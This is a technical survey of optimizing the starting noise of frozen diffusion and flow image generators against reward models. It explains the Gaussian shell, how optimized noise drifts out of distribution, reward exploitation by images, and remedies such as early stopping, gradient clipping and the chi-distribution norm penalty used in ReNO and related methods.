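# Keeping optimized diffusion noise within its Gaussian distribution

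## Optimizing the starting noise of a frozen image generator

Diffusion models are neural networks that make images by removing noise. Given a prompt, the program draws a long vector of random numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution (independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1), and the network turns that vector into an image over one or more denoising steps. The closely related flow models start from the same kind of vector. For a fixed prompt, this initial noise, z, largely determines the image, and some draws give much better images than others.

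Noise optimization searches for starting noise that produces a better picture. It leaves the pretrained generator unchanged and adjusts the noise z of a single image step by step to increase the finished picture's reward, a numerical score for something like beauty or agreement with the prompt. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, Gokul and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea for diffusion models under the name DOODL. *DITTO* (Novack, McAuley and colleagues, 2024) applied it to music, and *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) applied it to video models that predict what will happen when a robot acts. In every case, the network learned to denoise Gaussian noise, but nothing in the reward keeps z Gaussian. Optimization can therefore make the picture degrade or depart from the prompt even as its reward keeps rising. Remedies range from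 penalties on the length of z to methods that replace the search for a maximum with random sampling.

### From noise to image

Early diffusion samplers took about a thousand small steps and mixed fresh random numbers into the picture at each one. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network also supports a family of shorter procedures, 10 to 50 times faster. At step t of their sampler, DDIM, the network receives the noisy image x_t and estimates the noise in it, ε(x_t). Subtracting that estimate and rescaling gives a guess x̂₀ at the clean image. The sampler then builds a slightly less noisy image:

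x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − α_{t−1} − σ_t²) · ε(x_t) + σ_t · w_t

During generation, the schedule α rises from near 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean image). The vector w_t is fresh Gaussian noise, and σ_t sets how much of it is added.

Setting σ_t to zero at every step removes the last term and makes the sampler deterministic, so the same starting noise z always gives the same image for a fixed prompt. The whole chain of steps can then be written as one function G, with the image as G(z). Song and colleagues also pointed out that the deterministic rule resembles Euler's method for solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which is why researchers often call it ODE sampling. In Stable Diffusion, the open image model behind many of the experiments, z is an array of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, so its dimension d is 16,384. A separate decoder expands the denoised array into pixels.

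When σ_t is above zero, the sampler is stochastic, so the starting vector no longer determines the image. *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022) notes that stochastic sampling therefore has no single latent space (the set of inputs that index the images). In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) combine the initial noise and all the noise injected later into one long vector z, which makes the map from noise to image a fixed function again. This vector has roughly T·d entries for T steps, compared with d for deterministic sampling. For Stable Diffusion at 50 steps, that is more than 800,000 numbers to adjust.

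Tang and colleagues found that the reward increases faster in this larger space. They also argue that the best attainable reward can't be lower there, because the space includes deterministic sampling as the special case where the injected noise is set to the network's own noise estimates, suitably scaled. Removing that restriction can't lower the maximum. The argument is sound, but it covers only the reward, and some of the extra reward may come from noise vectors that no sampler would ever draw.

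### Climbing the reward

Written out, the problem is to maximize r(G(z)) over z, where r is the reward. The optimizer starts from an ordinary Gaussian draw z₀ and follows the gradient uphill with step size η:

z_{k+1} = z_k + η ∇_z r(G(z_k))

This plain version uses the Gaussian distribution only to choose the starting point. Some later methods instead sample from the reward-tilted distribution, which is the Gaussian reweighted by the reward. Tang and colleagues prove that no step lowers the expected reward if r(G(z)) is smooth enough and η is small enough. This guarantee applies to the score and holds even if the picture does not improve.

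Gradient ascent on the starting noise raises a score more effectively than generating many images and keeping the best. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, Tang and colleagues measured an average Aesthetic Score of 5.37 for plain samples. Keeping the best image from ten minutes of generation raised the average to 6.53, and three minutes of noise optimization raised it to 7.20.

Five rewards recur in this literature:

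- The Aesthetic Score rates how attractive a picture looks and takes no account of the prompt.
- CLIP score, or CLIPScore, measures how well picture and prompt match, using CLIP, a network that places images and texts in a common space.
- PickScore builds on a large version of CLIP and learns from people's choices between images.
- HPSv2 (Human Preference Score, version 2) builds on the same size and type of CLIP network, with different preference data.
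- ImageReward learns from human preferences too, but builds on BLIP, another network for images and text.

All five are differentiable networks, so each supplies a gradient with respect to the pixels. In *ReNO*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024) optimized them one at a time on SD-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion, and found that they measure different things. Optimizing CLIPScore raised the score on a separate test of whether objects had the requested colors from 0.55 to 0.66, while the Aesthetic Score fell from 5.65 to 5.48. Optimizing ImageReward raised the color score to 0.77 with hardly any aesthetic loss.

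For this reason researchers usually check a gain against a held-out reward, a second score that was not optimized. This check is less informative when the two rewards are similar. PickScore and HPSv2, for example, share a type of backbone, so a visual pattern that wrongly raises one score may well raise the other. Different kinds of tests provide stronger evidence. GenEval is a benchmark that uses an object detector to check for the requested objects, counts and colors. Eyring and colleagues raised SD-Turbo's mean GenEval score from 0.49 to 0.62 by optimizing four preference and alignment rewards together. Noise optimization can therefore produce real improvements, which the remedies aim to preserve.

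### What a gradient costs

Computing ∇_z r(G(z)) requires backpropagating from the score through the reward model and then the generator to z. To do this, standard software stores every intermediate result of the forward pass. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to the number of network calls, and a 50-step sampler makes 50 of them. Wallace and colleagues put the memory needed by this naive approach at close to a terabyte. Novack and colleagues report that even two or three steps can exhaust a graphics card's memory.

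Wallace and colleagues avoided the storage with an invertible sampler, which reconstructs each earlier state from the later one during the backward pass. The sampler runs two coupled copies of the image, which doubles the computation. They had considered gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed, but rejected it because, with memory held constant, the computation per backward pass would be multiplied by the number of steps. Novack and colleagues showed that checkpointing needs less computation than this in practice. The noisy images between steps take up far less memory than the network's internal activations, so a program can store all the images and recompute only the activations, which takes one additional network call per step. Tang and colleagues use the same technique. *AdjointDPM* (2023) keeps memory constant by solving a second differential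 equation backward in time to obtain the gradient.

Memory is only part of the difficulty. A gradient that passes through dozens of network calls can shrink toward nothing or blow up, a problem that *CARINOX* (2025) gives as a reason to work with one-step generators. These are networks that other researchers have distilled from a many-step model, training a student to reproduce in a single call what the teacher does in many. Eyring and colleagues built ReNO on such models. Their comparison with DOODL, and the figures that Tang and colleagues report for their own method, give a sense of the scale:

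| Method and generator | Denoising steps | Time per image | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOODL, Stable Diffusion 2.1, CLIP reward | 50 | 20 min | 40 GB |
| Tang and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5, one reward | 50 | 1–5 min | 15–20 GB |
| ReNO, SD-Turbo, CLIP reward | 1 | 10 s | 10 GB |
| ReNO, SD-Turbo, four rewards | 1 | 20 s | 15 GB |

The hardware and stopping points differ between the two groups, so the second row is only roughly comparable with the rest.

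A third option is to approximate the gradient. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) argues that full backpropagation through the sampler is often unnecessary and replaces it with a shortcut. Seo and colleagues, whose video models have up to about a million noise entries, skip the generator in the backward pass. They take the gradient of the reward with respect to the output video, multiply it by a constant, and use the result as the noise gradient. This saves much computation, but the update no longer follows the exact direction of steepest ascent.

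### The Gaussian shell

Whether an optimized z still counts as Gaussian noise depends on where Gaussian samples lie, and in high dimension nearly all of them have almost the same length. The squared length of z is the sum of the squares of d standard normal numbers. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and variance 2d. The length then concentrates near √d, with a standard deviation close to 1/√2, or about 0.71, whatever the dimension. For d = 16,384, the typical length is 128, and a draw shorter than 124 or longer than 132 is extremely rare. In a driving model with a million noise entries, the typical length is about 1,000 and the standard deviation is still about 0.71.

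Nearly all standard Gaussian noise thus lies in a thin layer around a sphere, the Gaussian shell. The generator was trained almost entirely on noise from this shell, and it does worse on noise outside it. In *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) changed the length of a noise vector while keeping its direction. Stable Diffusion's pictures got visibly worse as the length moved further above or below 128. They also scored worse on two automatic measures, one of which was how accurately an image classifier recognized the requested object.

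The Gaussian density at z is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), so it is highest at the all-zero vector, not on the shell. For d = 16,384, the density at zero exceeds the density on the shell by a factor of e^8192, roughly 10^3558. Yet draws near zero practically never happen, because the region around zero has so little volume. The surface area of a sphere of radius ρ grows as ρ^(d−1), which outpaces the fall in density until ρ reaches about √d. Multiplying the area by the density gives, up to a constant, the density of the vector's length, which follows a chi distribution. A standard tail bound puts the probability of drawing a vector shorter than 64, half the usual length, under 10^−2263.

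In information theory, the region where a distribution's draws land is called its typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) defines this set as the points whose negative log-density is close to its average value. The zero vector is outside the typical set of the Gaussian noise because its density is far too high. When Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion an all-zero vector with the prompt "black duck", the resulting image showed nothing recognizable. An optimizer that maximized the log-density of the noise vector z alongside the reward would pull z toward zero.

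The log-density of a standard Gaussian depends only on a vector's length, so the formal typical set is just the shell, and a vector can lie in it without looking like a random draw. *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) warns that the right length is necessary for a typical sample but not sufficient. A vector with 128 in one entry and zeros everywhere else has exactly the right length. Tang and colleagues tried a less extreme case, in which they drew a quarter of the entries at random and repeated them four times. Such a vector has a length near 128, and each entry on its own follows a Gaussian distribution, but the entries are not independent, and Stable Diffusion again produced a poor image.

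### Two kinds of reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what it is supposed to measure, or while making it worse. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) identifies it in text-to-image models when scores rise but people judge the images to be worse or notice undesirable visual patterns. According to *MIRA* (2025), optimizing z for the reward without restraint usually produces high contrast, oversaturated color and a generally unnatural look.

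Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In the first, the optimized image still looks like the generator's normal output, but the reward model overrates it. In the second, which they call out-of-distribution reward hacking, the optimized image is one that the pretrained generator would almost never produce from ordinary noise.

They demonstrate the second kind first on a toy diffusion model that had learned to place points in a ring, between 0.8 and 1.2 from the center. They rewarded closeness to a target well outside the ring, and after 1,000 gradient steps every generated point was outside the ring. Their image example rewards brightness, measured as the average pixel value, under the prompt "black duck". After 50 steps, Stable Diffusion v1.5 produced a white duck. A picture of a white duck is ordinary in itself but out of distribution for this prompt, so whether an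 image counts as ordinary has to be judged relative to what the user asked for.

Tang and colleagues identify the noise as one critical cause of such failures, though not the only one. As z drifts into regions that Gaussian sampling practically never reaches, the network receives inputs unlike those it trained on, its denoising errors grow, and the images leave the distribution it learned. If they are right, keeping z typical should prevent much of the damage. It does not protect against a shortcut, however, because ordinary noise passes every test of Gaussianity no matter how badly the reward overrates the resulting image. Partly for this reason, Eyring and colleagues combine four rewards, hoping that they won't share the same weaknesses.

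## How optimized noise leaves the Gaussian distribution

One gradient step hardly disturbs the noise, but drift builds up because successive steps tend to point in similar directions. This happens because the gradients of a reward at neighboring points are usually similar. For example, if a brighter sky raises the score at step 10, it probably still does at step 11. K steps of length δ in the same direction move z a distance of Kδ, whereas K steps in unrelated directions would move it only about √K · δ, since unrelated directions in high dimension are almost perpendicular.

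### Why the length changes late

Suppose ascent has moved the noise a total distance s from its starting point z₀, along a direction u of length 1. The new squared length is

‖z₀ + s·u‖² = ‖z₀‖² + 2s (z₀ · u) + s²

The first term is close to d. If u is unrelated to z₀, the product z₀ · u is a single standard normal number, usually between −2 and 2, so the middle term is tiny compared with d. This leaves

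‖z‖ ≈ √(d + s²)

For Stable Diffusion, with d = 16,384, a move of 10 lengthens the vector from 128 to about 128.4, which is less than the normal variation in length between ordinary draws. Along u, however, the same move is very large, because an ordinary draw's coordinate along a fixed direction is a standard normal number and exceeds 10 with a probability below 10^−23. The length grows slowly at first because it depends on s². A move of about 13.5 lengthens the vector by one standard deviation, while a move of 64 lengthens it to 143, more than 20 standard deviations too long.

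This comparison is meaningful only if the direction is fixed in advance. Every draw has a coordinate of about 128 along its own direction, so a large coordinate suggests an atypical draw only if the direction could have been chosen before seeing it, such as the one that raises all entries together. The formula also assumes that ascent moves roughly at right angles to z₀. A move of 10 straight outward would increase the length by the full 10.

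### Three forms of drift

Optimized noise can have the wrong length, the wrong mean or variance, or spatially correlated entries. These faults often occur together, but each can arise without the others being obvious. The table gives constructed examples for d = 16,384.

| Noise vector | Length | Mean of entries | Variance of entries | Correlation of horizontal neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary draw | 128 ± 0.7 | 0 ± 0.008 | 1 ± 0.011 | 0 ± 0.008 |
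| Every entry multiplied by 1.1 | 141 | 0 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Every entry multiplied by 0.8, then raised by 0.6 | 128 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Each value repeated over a 2 × 2 block | 128 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The squared length divided by d equals the squared mean plus the variance, so a variance that is too low can offset a mean that is too high, as in the third row. In the last row, the values are perfectly Gaussian and only their arrangement is wrong.

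Ascent is likely to produce spatial correlation because neighboring noise entries influence the same patch of the picture. A reward for brightness tends to push them the same way, which adds a smooth pattern to z. Smooth patterns occupy a few low spatial frequencies, where they are easy to detect. If a move of length 10 falls within ten frequency components, their combined energy rises from about 10 to about 110, while the energy of the whole vector rises only from 16,384 to 16,484, or 0.6%.

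These differences affect the generated image. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) tested several kinds of noise in FLUX, an image model with 65,536 noise entries, using the prompt "A car". The picture was clean when both the values and the power spectrum matched Gaussian noise, and visibly worse when either did not. The comparison shows only one prompt, but it agrees with the poor image that Tang and colleagues got from repeated noise.

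Correlation also appears in optimized noise. *FLINT* (2026) tracks the correlation between horizontal neighbors while optimizing noise to undo blur in face photographs, and reports that the noise gradually drifts toward the edge of the typical set. The optimization aimed to match a blurred photograph, so noise can drift even without a learned reward to exploit.

### Errors in the generator and the reward model

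A diffusion network learns from clean images mixed with Gaussian noise, and training minimizes its average error over those mixtures. Inputs that practically never occur, which can include optimized noise, contribute nothing to the average, so training does not constrain the network's output on them.

Smooth patterns in the optimized noise can plausibly cause errors in the image. In a training mixture of image and noise, a strong smooth pattern almost always comes from the clean image, because independent noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies. The network may therefore reproduce a smooth pattern in z as image content. In a multi-step sampler, this error also changes the input to the second step, which can then be atypical too. One-step generators don't accumulate errors this way, but they were also trained only with Gaussian noise.

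The reward model has a similar weakness. *MIRA* argues that reward models learn to judge the kinds of images that generators ordinarily make and become unreliable on others. The score can be split as r(x) = q(x) + e(x), where q is the real quality of image x and e is the reward model's error. Training has kept e fairly small on familiar images, but it can be large elsewhere. Because ascent follows the gradient of the sum, it favors directions that increase e as well as q. The errors would partly cancel out on average over random images, but an optimizer selects for the positive ones.

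*MIRA* illustrates the problem with an example in which noise optimization for the prompt "generate an image of a fly" produced a picture with a high Aesthetic Score but no fly. The example does not cleanly test whether the score is unreliable, because the Aesthetic Score does not depend on the prompt. Even a perfectly accurate aesthetic score would be high for an attractive picture of something else.

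### The ring and the duck

The ring and black-duck demonstrations by Tang and colleagues also connect drift in the noise with failures in the output. For the ring, the reward is

r(x) = −(x₁ − 1.4)² − (x₂ − 1.4)²

The reward is highest at the point (1.4, 1.4), which lies 1.98 from the center. The best point within the ring is on its outer edge, about 0.78 from that peak. If ascent had kept the samples within the learned distribution, they would have gathered there instead of leaving the ring. Tang and colleagues colored each sample by an indicator of how probable its noise is, computed from the mean and covariance of the noise entries. The indicator was high for samples inside the ring and near zero for those outside.

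The brightness example shows the same process over time. The indicator fell gradually as the duck went from black to white, and it was close to zero by about step 20 of 50, when the duck looked blue.

The individual entries need not have moved far. For their brightness experiments, Tang and colleagues used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.01, which moves an entry by about 0.01 per step when its gradient is steady. Twenty steps then shift an entry by roughly 0.2 at most, compared with a standard deviation of 1. Their sampler has about 836,000 noise entries, so the whole noise vector can still move a distance of 183. By the formula above, it would be only 2% longer.

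Brightness is a deliberately harsh test because the reward directly opposes the word "black". Tang and colleagues repeated the test with other animals, and with darkness as the reward, over 1,000 random seeds. Learned rewards produced slower drift. When they optimized the Aesthetic Score for the same "black duck" prompt, the indicator fell much less. They attribute this to the score itself penalizing out-of-distribution images. A learned reward can thus limit drift somewhat, as long as it still gives bad images low scores.

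### Fewer and smaller steps

Stopping early is the simplest precaution. Eyring and colleagues run ReNO for 10 to 50 steps and do not aim for the true optimum, which they expect to be an adversarial image that exploits the reward models. In one illustration, which also used a length penalty, they maximized one color channel in a picture of a car and minimized the other two. The car changed color first, then the background, and ten steps were enough for a satisfactory result.

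In *FLINT*'s test on 100 face images, almost all the optimization after about 10 steps was harmful. The reconstruction's pixel-by-pixel agreement with the original (PSNR) leveled off, while LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people, worsened by more than 35%.

Ten steps is not a general rule, however. The black duck had turned blue by step 20, well within ReNO's budget of 50, while the aesthetic run drifted more slowly. Step counts also mean little without step sizes. A sensible stopping point depends on the reward, the prompt and the optimizer, and the reward can't be used to tell when that point has passed, because it keeps rising.

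Gradient clipping instead limits how far z can move. It shortens the gradient whenever its norm exceeds a threshold c, so K steps of plain ascent with learning rate η can move z by at most Kηc. Eyring and colleagues set c to 0.1. Many optimizers also use momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. The common momentum setting of 0.9 increases the maximum distance by a factor of up to ten.

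Hwang and colleagues used a stricter gradient limit of 0.01. They optimized the Aesthetic Score on FLUX for 500 steps, with a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9. If the limit applies to the norm of the whole gradient, z could move at most about 5 in total, compared with its typical length of 256. Without a penalty on the noise, their images still developed cartoon-like artifacts, and held-out rewards fell as the Aesthetic Score rose. A move of 5 can be a large deviation if it is concentrated in one direction. Some of the damage may also have come from shortcuts in the reward, which no limit on drift would remove.

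Small learning rates, much like clipping, slow the optimization but barely change its path, so halving η and doubling the number of steps leads to nearly the same noise. They do prevent the optimizer from overshooting. Tang and colleagues lowered theirs to 0.001 for aesthetic runs with estimated gradients, where 0.01 could cause divergence. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, which is mainly about fine-tuning, argues that early stopping prevents collapse without addressing the causes of reward hacking. This applies to noise optimization too, where a short run is safer because it exploits the reward less, but it also gives up any real improvement that further steps could have brought.

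### Implicit regularization in D-Flow

Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues (2024), in *D-Flow*, argue that differentiating through the generator already provides some protection, which they call implicit regularization. Their analysis concerns deterministic samplers. Let g be the gradient of the reward with respect to the image, and let J be the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each image entry with respect to each noise entry. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Jᵀg. A small step of size η along it changes the image by

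δx ≈ η J Jᵀ g

The image therefore moves along g multiplied by JJᵀ, and usually not along g itself. For a model trained to zero loss and sampled with Euler steps of size h, Ben-Hamu and colleagues derive

J = ∏ₘ [(1 + h aₘ) I + h γₘ Vₘ]

The product runs over the sampling steps m, I is the identity matrix, and the noise schedule sets the numbers aₘ and γₘ. The matrix Vₘ is the covariance of all the clean images that could have produced the partly denoised image at step m. It is large in directions where these images differ, for example in a bird's pose, and close to zero where they agree. Over a full run, the first term shrinks every direction toward zero, because sampling has to remove the noise. The second term counteracts this shrinkage only in directions where the data vary. Multiplying by J and Jᵀ therefore suppresses the parts of the reward gradient that point away from the data.

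Suppose, for example, that the data are Gaussian with variance λ in some direction. The ideal generator multiplies z by √λ in that direction, and JJᵀ multiplies the reward gradient by λ. If λ is zero, the reward cannot move the image in that direction. Tang and colleagues give an example in which the data lie on a horizontal line segment and the reward is height. Points can move only along the segment, so the gradient with respect to the noise is zero and gradient ascent leaves the noise unchanged.

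In the same case, if λ is positive and the reward gradient in that direction is a constant g, each step adds η√λ g to the corresponding coordinate of z. After K steps the total is Kη√λ g, which grows without limit as K increases. Implicit regularization steers ascent toward directions in which the data vary, but it doesn't limit how far z moves along them. Real images vary in brightness, for example, so even with a perfect network, ascent can make an image brighter than anything in the training set.

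Real networks also don't reach the zero loss assumed above. They approximate the ideal Jacobian on inputs like those they trained on, and less training data supports the approximation as z moves away from those inputs. Tang and colleagues note that a zero Jacobian often marks the boundary of the learned distribution, since changes in the noise no longer move the sample there. In the ring example, an ideal model should have stopped the points at the outer edge, but all of them crossed it, which suggests that such approximation errors matter. Ben-Hamu and colleagues also note that, under mild assumptions, the sampling equation pairs every possible output with exactly one starting point, so even an image of pure static has some z that produces it.

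Ben-Hamu and colleagues' own experiments support a more limited claim. In one, they optimized noise to match 90% of the pixels of a photograph, using a model conditioned to generate a bulbul, a kind of songbird. The intermediate pictures stayed close to natural images and showed several kinds of bulbul. Most of their tasks needed no explicit penalty. But a real photograph minimizes this kind of loss, so the optimizer has a target within the data, which many rewards don't provide. When the measurements are noisy, the researchers also stop optimizing once the mismatch equals the known noise level. They still found a length penalty helpful in those cases.

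Later toy experiments with the same method show drift. *D-Flow SGLD* (2026) plots 1,000 starting points after D-Flow optimization on data shaped like an S-curve, and reports that solutions can end up far outside the typical set when nothing keeps the starting points plausible. *Source-Guided Flow Matching* (2025) instead finds that the optimized samples crowd around a single line and lose the diversity of the true distribution. Checking noise vectors one at a time would miss this, since each sample can look ordinary by itself.

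The closest parallel to reward optimization in *D-Flow* is its work on molecules, where the loss comes from a learned predictor of chemical properties. Ben-Hamu and colleagues adjusted the noise until the predicted property approached a target. Their average error for polarizability was 1.39, compared with 2.37 for the best specially trained model. However, the share of stable molecules fell from 72.1% with ordinary sampling to 59.0% after optimization, even with only five optimizer steps of up to five inner iterations each. After every step, they also reset each feature of the noise to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This corrects the length of the noise as well, so something other than its mean, variance or length must have damaged the molecules.

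## Penalizing the length of the noise vector

The simplest explicit guard against drift is a penalty on the length of z. Instead of the reward alone, the optimizer maximizes

r(G(z)) − λ P(‖z‖)

Here P is the penalty, which depends only on the length of the noise vector, and λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the reward. The penalty must be lowest on the Gaussian shell, but the most familiar candidate has its minimum elsewhere.

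### Why the Gaussian log-density fails

That candidate is the Gaussian log-density, −‖z‖²/2 plus a constant, which peaks at the zero vector. Its gradient is −z, so adding it to the objective with weight λ turns each ascent step into

z_{k+1} = (1 − ηλ) z_k + η ∇_z r(G(z_k))

The first term shrinks z by the same fraction at every step. If ηλ is 0.01 and the reward gradient is negligible, 50 steps shorten an ordinary draw from 128 to 77, a length that Gaussian noise practically never has. A reward gradient can stop the shrinkage only where the two terms balance, at z = ∇r/λ. The length there is ‖∇r‖/λ, which depends on how steep the reward is, not on √d. A weight λ that gives 128 for one prompt will therefore generally give a different length for another.

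### A minimum on the shell

The norm penalty avoids this problem by scoring the length under its own distribution, the chi distribution. With ρ written for ‖z‖, its density is

p(ρ) = ρ^(d−1) e^(−ρ²/2) / (2^(d/2−1) Γ(d/2))

The denominator, which contains the gamma function Γ, does not depend on ρ. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping constants gives the penalty:

P(ρ) = ρ²/2 − (d − 1) log ρ

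The first term is the one that pulled z toward zero. The second pushes z outward because larger spheres have more surface area. The derivative is ρ − (d − 1)/ρ, so the two effects cancel at ρ = √(d − 1), which is 127.996 for d = 16,384.

The second derivative is 1 + (d − 1)/ρ², which equals 2 at the minimum. Near the shell, the penalty therefore rises by almost exactly the square of the error in length:

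P(ρ) ≈ P_min + (ρ − √(d − 1))²

The penalty is about 4 nats higher at a length of 126 or 130 than at 128. A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, so a 4-nat difference makes a length e⁴, or about 55, times less likely. At a length of 143, the penalty is about 217 nats higher than at 128.

To use the penalty in gradient ascent, the program needs its gradient with respect to z:

∇_z P = (1 − (d − 1)/‖z‖²) z

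The penalty's gradient is always a multiple of z, so the penalty can lengthen or shorten the vector but can't change the proportions between its entries. At the minimum, the penalty's curvature is 2 along the radius and 0 in the other 16,383 directions, so an optimizer can move z along the sphere without changing the penalty.

### From interpolation to ReNO

Samuel and colleagues used this chi likelihood in 2023 for a different purpose, to blend noise vectors. They ran the sampler backward from photographs to find noise that would reproduce each one, then looked for new noise in between. Plain averaging fails because independent draws largely cancel, which makes the result too short. The midpoint of two draws has a length of about 128/√2, or 91, and the average of 25 draws has a length of about 26.

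Their method looks for a path between two noise vectors that minimizes the total of −log p(ρ) along the path. Each unit of distance adds about 0.57 nats to this total on the shell, but about 1,580 at the midpoint of a straight line between two independent draws, so the best path bends around the empty interior. To blend several vectors, they search for a central point whose paths to all of them have low totals.

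For 50 ImageNet classes, a pretrained classifier checked whether the images Stable Diffusion generated from the blends showed the right object. The plain average gave 0% accuracy. Stretching it to the right length raised accuracy to 28.0%, so length mattered. A center computed on the sphere gave 40.8%. It has the same length as the stretched average, so the difference in accuracy must come from the direction of the noise. The center found with the chi likelihood gave 67.2%.

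Samuel and colleagues used such centers as starting points for a separate method that optimizes noise to depict rare objects. The centers did not constrain the optimization, but starting from them cut its time from 298 to 29 seconds, plus 25 seconds to find the center.

Eyring and colleagues added the chi penalty to reward ascent itself in ReNO, citing Samuel and colleagues and *D-Flow* as precedents. Their full objective is

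Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(G(z)) + 0.01 · [(d − 1) log‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2]

The sum runs over four rewards, and the bracket is the negative of P. The weights wᵢ mainly compensate for the rewards' different scales, since PickScore usually lies between 20 and 30 while HPSv2 lies between 0.2 and 0.4. After adjusting for scale, ImageReward has four times the weight of HPSv2 or CLIPScore and eight times that of PickScore.

*CARINOX* (2025) keeps the penalty and its weight but changes most of the other settings. Two of its rewards, DA Score and VQA Score, come from models that answer questions about whether the picture matches the prompt.

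| Setting | ReNO | CARINOX |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and weights | ImageReward 1, HPSv2 5, PickScore 0.05, CLIPScore 1 | HPS, ImageReward, DA Score and VQA Score, 1 each |
| Weight of the norm penalty | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ascent steps | 50 | 50 |
| Starting draws per image | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient limit | 0.1 for the whole sum | 0.01 for each reward |
| Learning rate | 5, or 10 for larger images | 1 |

The penalty adds almost nothing to the run time because it needs only the length of z. ReNO takes 50 seconds per image on an A100 graphics card with HyperSDXL, the slowest of its generators, which makes images of 1024 × 1024 pixels. ReNO returns the image with the highest total reward from the whole run, not counting the penalty, so it can return an image made from badly drifted noise.

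### How strongly the penalty acts

A weight of 0.01 makes the penalty quite weak. For noise of Stable Diffusion's size, the penalty at a length of 130 is 0.04. ImageReward has a weight of 1 and mostly ranges from −2 to 2, so an improvement of one hundredth of that range offsets the penalty. The penalty reaches 1 only at a length of about 138. The weight widens the accepted spread of lengths tenfold, from a standard deviation of 0.7 to one of 7.

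The penalty could still matter in ReNO. With a learning rate of 5 and gradients clipped at 0.1, 50 steps of plain gradient ascent can move z by at most 25, but ReNO's momentum of 0.9 raises that bound to about 205. A move of 205 at right angles to the starting noise would lengthen z from 128 to about 240. Actual moves are probably much smaller, since Eyring and colleagues observe that the optimized images still share significant details with the initial ones. ReNO clips the sum of the reward and penalty gradients, so clipping shortens the step without changing the balance between the two.

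The penalty matters much less with the settings in *CARINOX*. Its four clipped reward gradients add up to at most 0.04 per step, so plain ascent, which its update formula describes, can move z by at most 2 in 50 steps. A move of that size at right angles to the starting noise changes the length by less than 0.02. Even with momentum like ReNO's, z could move by at most about 16, which would make the length about 129 if the move were again at right angles. Clipping alone would therefore keep the length close to normal.

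Eyring and colleagues did not run ReNO without the penalty. Their results show that the full method improves images, but not how much of the improvement comes from the penalty rather than from clipping, early stopping or the combination of four rewards. They credit the car's survival in their colored-car illustration to a well-calibrated generator and to noise that stayed in distribution, but they show no unpenalized run for comparison.

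### Local peaks

Min, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORIGEN*, object to how the penalized search behaves. Their task is to make objects in a picture face a requested direction. A network estimates each object's orientation, and the reward is highest when the estimate matches the request.

They combine the reward and the penalty into a single function:

Φ(z) = η₁ r(G(z)) − η₂ P(‖z‖)

The penalized update is z_{k+1} = z_k + ∇Φ(z_k), which is ordinary gradient ascent on a modified reward. Only the starting point is random, and it determines the outcome. In the limit of many small steps, Gaussian starting points converge to the peaks of Φ. Min and colleagues call this mode-seeking and add that the ascent may settle on a local peak where the reward is too low to be useful.

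Such a run can stop only where the reward gradient and the penalty gradient cancel. The penalty gradient is radial, so the reward gradient there must be radial or zero, and no small move along the sphere would raise the reward to first order. A minor local peak on the sphere meets this condition as fully as the highest peak does, and the penalty doesn't help the optimizer leave it.

Min and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-dimensional flow model whose data form two clusters, at (4, 0) and (−4, 0). The reward is close to 0 at the first center and about −0.9 at the second. Near the second center, the gradient points toward that lower peak, and the higher one is too far away to have a noticeable effect. ReNO failed to reproduce the target reward-tilted distribution.

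The two-dimensional setting exaggerates how much variety in length the penalty removes. Most Gaussian draws in two dimensions have lengths between about 0.3 and 2.4, and the penalty pulls all of them toward 1. In 16,384 dimensions, the lengths are already nearly equal, so the penalty removes hardly any variety. The other harm, the contraction onto reward peaks, doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

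Evidence from images is less direct. Min and colleagues ran ReNO with a penalty weight of 0.01 on FLUX-schnell, a fast version of FLUX. The estimated orientation was within 22.5° of the request in 79.6% of cases for single objects, but only 47.8% when prompts named several. Their own method, which adds random noise at each step, did better on both tests. They attribute ReNO's results to local peaks in the reward, but they only presume that such peaks are abundant. More objects also make the task harder for any method.

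*CARINOX* shows similar failures with a different reward. When ReNO optimized ImageReward on SD-Turbo, some final images still lacked a requested object, such as a blue book or a mouse. The optimization may have reached a local peak, but the reward model may also have failed to detect that the object was missing. To depend less on one starting point, *CARINOX* optimizes five noise draws separately and keeps the image with the best score. Using more than five brought little further improvement.

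This objection applies to maximization in general, since the ascent would stay deterministic under any fixed penalty on the noise. It matters more when the goal is a varied set of images, because variety is lost when many starting points lead to the same few peaks. A single peak may be enough for someone who wants one good image, provided that the reward there is high and the noise is still typical.

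### A shift that barely changes the length

Min and colleagues also point out that penalized ascent does not directly prevent z from moving far from the Gaussian distribution. The simplest deviation that the penalty misses adds the same number a to every entry of an ordinary draw. The new squared length is

‖z‖² + 2a Σᵢ zᵢ + d a²

With d = 16,384 and a = 0.1, the last term is 164 and the middle term is usually between −51 and 51. A draw of typical length therefore grows from 128 to about 128.6, an increase of less than one standard deviation.

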